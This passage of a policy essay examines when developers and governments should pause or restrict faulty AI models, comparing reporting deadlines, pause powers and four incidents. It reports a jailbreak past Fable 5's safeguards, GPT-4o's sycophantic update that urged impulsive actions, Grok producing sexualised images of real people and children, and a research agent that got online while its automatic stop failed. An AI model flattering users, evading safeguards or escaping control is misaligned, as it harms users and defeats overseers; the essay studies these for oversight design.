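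An expiry date would prevent this. The limit for an urgent repair in the tier table, about three weeks, could also apply to a restriction imposed without notice. After that, the developer would have to lift the restriction or announce it as a lasting change, with reasons and its usual notice period. Some repairs will take longer, and the developer could then extend the restriction, but it would have to announce the extension.

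Notice can also do harm, because telling all customers that a particular prompt gets past the safeguards would reveal the technique to attackers. The developer then has reason to keep the technique secret, but hardly ever to hide the restriction itself. A pharmacy whose software suddenly refuses questions about opioids will spend hours looking for a fault in its own code unless the developer tells it about the change.

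### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Governments have mostly required developers to report incidents, but a report doesn't stop a model from doing harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes reporting from response. Reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Response means containing the incident, reducing the harm and recovering from it, often under time pressure. The forum warns that a legal duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond.

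| Rule | Deadline for the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In use, for companies that have signed it |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
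| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European code requires more than one report. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, companies must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective action. An early report can leave the cause blank, which partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause already. The forum's members are the companies that would have to file, so its preference for narrow definitions and longer deadlines is unsurprising.

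None of these deadlines is a safe guide to how fast to act. A fault that harms 10 people a day will harm 30 in 72 hours and 150 in 15 days, and a developer that did nothing about it in that time could still report on time. The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident.

Many serious faults would not have to be reported in California. SB 53 covers incidents such as harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Stolen model weights and loss of control count if they lead to death or injury. A medical chatbot that gives a few patients the wrong dose probably would not count, though it could easily be an emergency under the tiers.

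### Duties to correct, withdraw or disable

The EU AI Act sometimes requires action on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform the organisations that distribute and use the system. Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must suspend it if normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

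Article 20 requires the provider to act "immediately", which is stricter than any of the reporting deadlines, but it lets the provider choose the measure. A provider could therefore follow the tiers by disabling one feature within the hour and taking longer over the repair.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the date has moved. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026.

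| Provision of the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents and possible corrective measures (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (including Article 93) | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers correct, withdraw, disable or recall high-risk systems, and users suspend them (Articles 20 and 26) | Moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
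| The same duties for AI built into regulated products | Moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

On that timetable, the clearest duty to act, in Article 20, won't apply until the end of 2027. It also won't cover many of the faults discussed here, because it applies to high-risk systems and not to general-purpose models as such. A chatbot's developer has this duty only if the chatbot itself counts as a high-risk system.

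China's 2023 rules on generative AI already combine the two kinds of duty. Article 14, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, requires providers to remove or disable unlawful content promptly, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report to the authorities. Putting containment before repair is sensible. But the duties apply to unlawful content, which in China includes political speech the government dislikes, so much of what providers must remove quickly is not dangerous to anyone.

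A duty to act also makes sense only if the company is able to act. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it could roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. Few companies have published such a figure. A 12-hour rollback would meet the proposed one-day limit for urgent faults but miss the one-hour limit for emergencies, unless Z.ai could first contain the fault with one of the faster restrictions it says it has also tested.

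### Who can order a pause

If a developer won't act, the Commission can now use Article 93 of the AI Act to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 sets no timetable, and the Commission has to evaluate the model before it can ask for a reduction in systemic risk. The process therefore suits a danger that builds up over months better than an immediate one, such as an agent that is already deleting files.

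Chinese regulators have a more direct power under Article 21 of the same 2023 rules. They can order a provider to correct a violation, and to suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

The United States has no law written for this purpose, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit who abroad may receive sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The directive covered foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, and Anthropic responded by disabling the two models for everyone.

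Export controls are quick but poorly suited to a faulty model, because they restrict categories of people and most faults have nothing to do with nationality. A US company whose American staff used the model lawfully lost access along with everyone else. An order that named the fault and set a deadline would let the developer choose the narrowest measure that worked, and officials could still demand a full pause if that measure failed.

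They also leave the developer little room to object. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control law from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, which would make that position difficult to contest.

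The government's arrangements for new models have a similar problem. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, gave the government 30 days' access to certain models before release and expressly rejected mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for developers in early August but did not publish it. By October, Conner (2026) had described the result as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions* and asked which models it covered. Developers can't easily plan for a pause, or explain one to their customers, when they can't read the rules.

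### The proposals before Congress

Three bills, none of which is law, would give the government explicit power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that they share a basic structure: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, an evaluation system and no override of stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsor | Stage in early December 2026 | Approach |
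|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Revision of a July bill | Independent evaluators, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Introduced on 3 December | Independent evaluators, with approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft of 2 December | Government evaluators inside companies, with binding standards and emergency halting orders |

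The SAFE AI Act separates emergencies from everything else most clearly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would get this authority almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. They criticise the long wait, and they are probably right about the standards and evaluations. But if only one part can start early, it should be the emergency power, even though officials would then have few evaluators to help them decide what counts as an emergency during those 18 months.

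MONITOR's licensing is mostly a check before release. It would help less with a fault that appears only once millions of people use the model, because the model would already be approved.

The original FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the most detail about what happens after an order. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the developer could then ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order. The bill would have made this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier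 model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have stopped the government from using export controls instead, or it might just have led officials to give a different reason.

A separate House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would also require large developers to build the means to do so. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* lists the required abilities, which include stopping a model's operations, ending users' access and suspending risky accounts or uses. This requirement is the part of the bill most worth copying, because these abilities would be useful even if nobody ever issued an order.

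Fines may not be enough to make a company obey. Ignoring a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act could cost up to $20 million a day, and violating the July FRONTIER Act could cost up to $10 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year from one model would lose about $137 million a day by pausing it. The July FRONTIER Act also made wilful violations a crime, which executives would probably take more seriously than the fine.

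### Speed and the right to contest an order

Anthropic's draft bill would make a model much harder to block. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Next Web reported in October that officials would have to prove their case to a court. Under the bill, the government could not block a chatbot for driving users to suicide, however many died, because that cause isn't on the list.

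Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The case for making it hard is that officials can misuse the power to switch off a company's main product, for example to punish the company for criticising them, and that even an honest mistake cuts off everyone who depends on the model. Both are good reasons to hold a hearing, but they don't settle whether it has to come before the pause.

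The evidence rule from the tier table can help decide whether the hearing or the pause order should come first. Under that rule, pausing is better when p × h is greater than c, where p is again the chance that the fault is real, h is the daily harm from the fault, and c is the daily harm from the pause. Over a wait of D days for a hearing, the expected harm is p × h × D if the hearing comes first and c × D if the order comes first. D cancels out, so the same rule applies however long the wait.

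Suppose a fault would harm 10 people a day, the pause harms 4, and the fault is as likely as not to be real.

| Time until the hearing | Hearing first | Order first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50 | 40 |
| 2 days | 10 | 8 |

Pausing first is slightly better in both rows, but shortening the wait makes far more difference than changing whether officials or judges act first. The order matters more if the fault is spreading. If its daily harm doubled each day, a five-day wait for a hearing would lead to 155 expected harms, compared with 20 from pausing first.

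European product law already works roughly this way. Before national authorities order a company to correct or withdraw an AI system under Article 79 of the AI Act, they must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. If the danger is too urgent to wait, they can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the order promptly.

The burden of proof is harder to place. The July FRONTIER Act put it on the Secretary, which is fair to a developer that would otherwise have to prove its model harmless. But the developer holds the usage logs, and an official who can't see them may be unable to prove a real danger. The burden can stay with the government if the developer must hand over the relevant logs as soon as the order arrives and a refusal can count as evidence against it at the hearing.

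### What a later review can put right

A review can lift a mistaken order, restore access and make the agency publish its reasons. It can also compensate businesses for lost sales, if the law allows, and correct the threshold that led to the mistake so that the next official doesn't repeat it.

A later remedy can't undo the harm to people whose crisis-line calls went unanswered during a pause, or bring back customers who moved to a competitor and saw no reason to return. In *Malette*, the court could award the patient money for a transfusion she had refused, but it couldn't reverse the transfusion. The same is true of harm from mistakenly leaving a model running, and the victims may be harder to find because many won't know that a model was involved.

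Review can also come too late. A pause of two or three weeks may end before a court hears the case, and a judge may then see nothing left to rule on. The agency could issue the same kind of order a year later without knowing whether the first was lawful. The July FRONTIER Act would at least create a record, since it requires every order to be sent to Congress, with further reports twice a year. Reviewers should rule on the reasons for an order even after it has ended.

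Reviewers should also judge a pause order by what officials knew when they issued it. A justified pause can look like a mistake afterwards, because it leaves visible losses and no disaster. As with over-triage, good decisions can produce many false alarms. If an estimated 30% chance of a real fault is enough to justify a pause, about seven in ten such pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. A reviewer who treats those as failures will teach officials to wait for proof. The reviewer should instead check the 30% estimate against a run of past orders, which is possible only if officials record the estimate before they know whether the fault was real.

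## Recorded AI incidents judged by the tiers

Past incidents can be judged by the same standard, with each decision assessed on what people knew when they made it. Five times matter for each incident: when the fault began to reach people, when somebody who could act learned of it, when they decided what to do, when the harm stopped or slowed, and when normal service returned. Each incident gets two tiers, one based on what people knew then and one on what they learned later. No company used these tiers, so every tier below is a later judgement based on published accounts.

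### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of trusted partners who use it to defend software against attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
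| By 12 June | US officials learn that Amazon researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives an export-control order and suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone. Fable 5 had been available for three days and was then unavailable for almost 19 days. Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers had a fallback, though a weaker one.

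According to CNAS, officials argued that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic had not immediately fixed it and disabled access. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Officials had good reason to take the report seriously, because Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and had little to gain from exaggerating a fault in one of them.

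Anthropic disputed almost all of this the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it had found that other public models could detect them without a jailbreak. It objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow finding, and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

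Neither account gives the hour when Anthropic first heard of the technique. Anthropic may have had two days to fix the fault or almost no time, and the fairness of the officials' complaint depends heavily on how long it had.

By 30 June, Anthropic had tested the finding more thoroughly and found that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This was not in the statement of 12 June. Every model Anthropic tested could also write such code, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

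These results come from the company with the most to gain from them, and CNAS still described the severity as contested on 26 June. But the other models are widely available, so an outsider with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. The end of the export controls doesn't settle the dispute, because officials may have decided either that the fault was minor or that Anthropic had repaired it.

### Whether officials had time to check

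The fault was urgent, judging by what officials knew on 12 June. A trusted partner held the technique, and neither side's account mentions an attacker using it, so waiting an hour was unlikely to cause serious harm. But the fault couldn't wait for weeks, because if several companies had found ways past the safeguards within three days, attackers might soon do the same.

Staff have about a day to contain an urgent fault and are supposed to reproduce it first. In that time, officials could have tried the same tasks on GPT-5.5 to see whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. CNAS wants the government to set up a standing process in which government specialists would reproduce a reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before anyone chose a response.

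Officials could reply that a day was too long to leave such a capable model exposed. Suppose they thought there was a 50% chance that the jailbreak gave attackers something new, and a 5% chance that attackers would find it within a day. The chance of harm during a day of testing would then be 2.5%, so pausing for that day would be worthwhile only if a successful attacker could do more than 40 times as much harm as the pause. Someone who feared an attack on a power grid could reasonably believe that, so the disagreement is partly about how dangerous Fable 5 was without its safeguards.

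Judging by what Anthropic found later, the fault needed at most a routine fix, because a jailbreak with no capability gain is at the bottom of the company's CJS scale. It's fair to worry that every developer could excuse its own model by pointing to the others, but in this case the others included a Chinese model that the US government could not have withdrawn.

The order's scope is harder to defend than its speed. The reported fault was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5's users didn't need one, because Anthropic had already given them a version with fewer safeguards. Suspending Mythos 5 therefore did nothing to contain the fault, and for two weeks or more it deprived defenders of a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. Officials may have had a separate concern about foreigners using Mythos 5, but the Amazon report didn't support it.

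A narrower measure might also have worked for Fable 5. Its classifiers already blocked some cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model until it had a fix. That would have irritated programmers, but people using the model to draft letters would not have noticed.

### The price of the new classifier

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may still answer, but Anthropic says the answer wouldn't have enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Those requests go to Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of no answer.

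If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the classifier was a poor trade, because it protects hardly anyone and gives programmers false alarms every day. It makes more sense as a precaution in case Anthropic was wrong, or as a condition of getting the model back.

Eighteen days is a long time to repair a fully paused model. Negotiation may have taken up some of that time, since CNAS reports that talks were still under way on 26 June.

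### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o without being ordered to. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

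The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored the results for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them had the faulty version for about five days.

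Once staff had decided to act, they handled the fault well, working in the same order as surgeons doing damage control. They first changed the prompt, which took hours and contained much of the harm, so the engineers could then take a day over the rollback.

Most of the delay came earlier, because OpenAI's tests could hardly have caught the fault. The company had given the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But people tend to like being agreed with, so a flattering model can do better on such a test than an honest one. The training had a similar bias because it had begun to reward answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and later said that this was the wrong choice.

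At that stage the decision was elective. Nobody depended on the new version, so OpenAI could have tested it for another week with little downside. By Sunday, the fault was urgent. Most users were getting answers that were merely annoying or misleading, but some were asking for advice about their health or relationships. The prompt change came well within the one-day limit if the day starts when staff recognised the problem. It's less clear that OpenAI met the limit if the day starts with the first credible complaint, because the company doesn't say when that complaint arrived.

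Later evidence makes the fault look more serious. OpenAI later reported that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning. If the same share held in April, about 750,000 of these users were on ChatGPT each week. The suggested threshold for an emergency comes to about 17 serious and irreversible harms a week, which the update would have crossed if it led to such harm for one in 45,000 of them each week. OpenAI did not estimate that rate in either of its accounts, so the later evidence puts the incident in the urgent tier and possibly the emergency tier.

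That uncertainty was a reason to change the prompt sooner. Engineers can easily reverse a prompt change, and users lose only some flattery. A cluster of complaints on Saturday would have been enough evidence to change the prompt, even if the rollback required more.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The harm was much easier to see when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting sexualised pictures of real people on X, Musk's social network. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering real photos. People used it to make women and children in photos appear undressed.

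Some of the misuse may have begun earlier. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly.

There are two main estimates of the scale. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used AI to help analyse a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the resulting estimate as about 3 million out of 4.6 million. The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers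 11 days rather than nine. Neither estimate measures how many people appeared in the images.

CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children, or one every 41 seconds (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

X knew of the problem by 5 January at the latest, when the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted it and set a deadline of 9 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). At CCDH's average rate, Grok made about 8,400 sexualised images of children in those four days, and would have made about 90 in the hour that the emergency tier allows.

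This was clearly an emergency. Nobody can recall an image once other people have saved it. The pictures were public, so staff could confirm the fault in minutes. The company could easily have stopped the system from altering photos of real people for everyone on 5 January and worked out a narrower rule afterwards, because this was a single feature, only days old in this form, and nobody's safety depended on it. The counts published later in January confirmed the tier.

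### Restrictions that left other routes open

The first restriction limited who could use the feature, but the fault was in what the feature would do. DW explains that the company wanted to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. Paying users are easier to trace, which may deter some of them, but a subscriber could still use the tool to digitally undress a stranger.

The restriction also left most routes to image editing open. TechSpot found that it blocked free users only when they made requests in public replies to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its phone app, and the separate Grok app was unchanged.

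On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also began to block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter images through an edit button. The following week, Engadget cited reports that the separate app was still undressing people in images. The harm therefore has no single end date. After announcing a restriction, a developer should have someone try every route to the function from an ordinary account before recording the fault as contained.

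Many of the images were probably legal, and "sexualised" is a looser standard than "unlawful". That might have justified taking a week or two to write a careful rule for adults in swimwear, but it didn't justify leaving the feature on in the meantime, and it has no bearing on the images of children. The company also didn't seem to take the early reports seriously. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) records that journalists who asked about the problem initially got only the reply "legacy media lies".

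Regulators contacted X quickly but took much longer to reach a result. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January and kept it open after welcoming X's new measures three days later. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates in mid-October. The European Commission is also investigating. In the week that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it has. An investigation that takes most of a year can establish blame and deter other companies, but it can't contain an emergency. Ofcom's first contact, four days before the first restriction, may have done more to contain this one, though X was also under pressure from the press and other governments.

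Microsoft and Meta had acted faster in earlier cases. Microsoft withdrew Tay 16 hours after its launch in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica three days after its launch in 2022. Those times include detecting the problem, deciding what to do and acting. Neither model returned as a regular public service. Few users depended on them, which may have made those decisions easier, but Grok's editing feature was just as new. X's reluctance to treat the images as a fault better explains its delay.

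### A research run that continued after an alert

A shorter incident, which involved no customers, happened during a research training run on 20 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the problem began and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, and OpenAI said it would not resume training that model.

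Pausing a research run wastes some computing time but doesn't cut off any users, so even weak evidence was enough to justify stopping it. The run belonged in the emergency tier as a precaution, given what staff knew when they acknowledged the alert. They then took more than two hours to stop it, which should have taken minutes. The published times don't show how much of that time they spent deciding and how much they spent trying to stop the run.

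OpenAI can now stop a research model much faster, in 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind this stop, which is built to halt the model's output even if the system itself goes down. This addresses the failed automatic stop. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the model, so if staff first discuss an alert for two hours, the model will run for two hours and 35 seconds.

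### Detecting, deciding and acting

| Incident | Began | Detected | Decided | Contained | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | By 12 June | 12 June | 12 June | 26 June for some Mythos 5 users, 1 July for Fable 5 |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27 April | Night of 27 April, in part | About 29 April |
| Grok images | By 29 December 2025 | By 5 January 2026 | 9 January, again on 14 January | 14 January, in part | Not applicable |
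| OpenAI research run | 20 September 2026 | 12 minutes later | Not published | About 2.5 hours after the alert | Not resumed |

| Incident | Tier on what people knew then | Tier on what they learned later | Where most time was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Urgent | Elective, or no action | Restoring access after a quick decision |
| GPT-4o update | Urgent | Urgent, possibly emergency | Detecting |
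| Grok images | Emergency | Emergency | Deciding |
| OpenAI research run | Emergency, as a precaution | Unclear from the times alone | Deciding or acting |

A faster off switch would have made little difference to the three deployed systems. Anthropic suspended its models on the day the order came, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt within hours of recognising the fault. X took at least four days to restrict anything, although it could have disabled the feature at any point. The laparotomy audit found a similar delay in hospitals, where patients with the most time-critical conditions often waited hours before anyone decided to operate.

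Each delay needed a different remedy. OpenAI needed a test that did not reward flattery. X needed a rule, written before launch, that the feature would be switched off at once if it produced sexual images of children, and an engineer with the authority to do so. In the Fable 5 case, the government decided before anyone had compared the model with its rivals, and a day of tests might have spared users most of the 19 days that followed.

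These judgements are easier to make in hindsight. If Amazon's technique had turned out to give attackers a new ability, the same order on the same evidence would look prudent. OpenAI's testers look perceptive because the update failed, but testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year before it published its account, and it doesn't say how often testers had such doubts. If they have doubts before every launch, those doubts can't help OpenAI decide which launch to stop. X can't make this defence, because the evidence against Grok was public while the company was still deciding.

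Four incidents are also far too few to show how AI companies usually behave. A single Microsoft service had 156 serious incidents in three months, and hardly any of them made the news. Cases become famous when a company is slow, when a government steps in or when the harm is visible to everyone, so developers probably make decisions faster, and detect faults more slowly, than these four cases suggest. Users could see the flattery and the images, but a medical chatbot that gives one person in a million the wrong dose may run for months without anyone connecting the deaths.
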